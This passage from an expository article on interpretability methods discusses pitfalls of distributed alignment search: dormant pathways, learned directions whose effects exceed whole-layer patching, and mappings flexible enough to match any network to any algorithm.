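Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smaller GPT-2, on the task with repeated names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no remaining preference on average. Patching along the direction scored 46.7%, while patching all of the MLP's activations scored −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the score fell to 13.5%. A direction in the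 residual stream kept most of its effect after a similar removal, with its score falling from 140.7% to 127.5%, and further experiments supported its role in the task.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the tiny network, because rotating its activations gives an equivalent network in which the "illusory" direction carries the input. They reply that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components.

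Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. This is a concern for any experiment that amplifies features or forces heads to attend to particular words. Researchers can compare the patched activations with those from ordinary runs. They can also check whether the components between the intervention and the output respond as predicted, as Merullo and colleagues did with the mover heads.

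Testing a direction on a second task will not necessarily reveal a dormant pathway, because a direction that can promote a particular name by an unusual route in one task may promote the same name in another. A dormant pathway is a less plausible explanation when the tasks have different correct answers, as the questions about China do.

### Effects larger than the whole layer's

Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when a direction was trained to produce a large effect, a larger change in the output is not stronger evidence that it is the right direction, though researchers often treat it that way. They compare each learned direction with a patch that copies the whole state at the same place. Copying the state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

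For small changes, the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole. Suppose two activations differ between runs by (3, 2), and the output responds to them with weights (1, −1). Copying both changes the output by 3 − 2 = 1. Copying only the first changes it by 3, three times as much, because the patch leaves out the second activation, which would have lowered the output by 2.

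Tanyel and Ayvaz learned a direction for whether a film review was positive in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, just before the output. Intervening on this direction changed the model's answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. They then changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than reward ever larger effects. Across 14 models, this brought the direction's effect close to that of replacing the input.

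At most of the places tested within the networks, patching along directions trained for a large effect had a larger effect than copying the whole state. At some of those places, copying the whole state had no significant effect. A test of generality should therefore include copying the whole state in both tasks. If that has no effect in the second task but patching along a learned direction does, the direction may be activating something that the model does not normally use in that task.

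This check would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, which scored 46.7% while the whole MLP scored −8%. It would also have flagged the residual-stream direction, which scored higher than the 123.6% from copying the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues have separate evidence for the residual-stream direction, so a higher score than the whole component's does not prove a direction wrong, but the extra effect is not further evidence for it.

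Huang and colleagues trained their directions with an objective that also rewards a larger effect, so their effect sizes could be inflated too. Their main result is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures how well the interventions separate right answers from wrong ones on prompts not used in training.

### Mappings that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search uses only linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, a flexible enough mapping from activations to an algorithm's variables can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations.

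A powerful mapping, like a flexible probe, can compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, even if the network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the repeated-names task in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to solve the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this trivial result, but it assumes that the model encodes the relevant concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, which offers some support for the assumption. However, some small recurrent networks do encode causal variables non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some concepts non-linearly too. A linear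 search that fails to find a shared representation therefore doesn't establish that the model uses different representations in the two tasks.

Researchers can also measure how complex the mapping has to be to produce a match. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, so a match with a simple mapping is more informative than a match that needs a complex one. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline, as it does for probes. In a test across tasks, researchers should freeze the mapping after the first task, because a flexible mapping could match the second task's algorithm separately if it were refitted.
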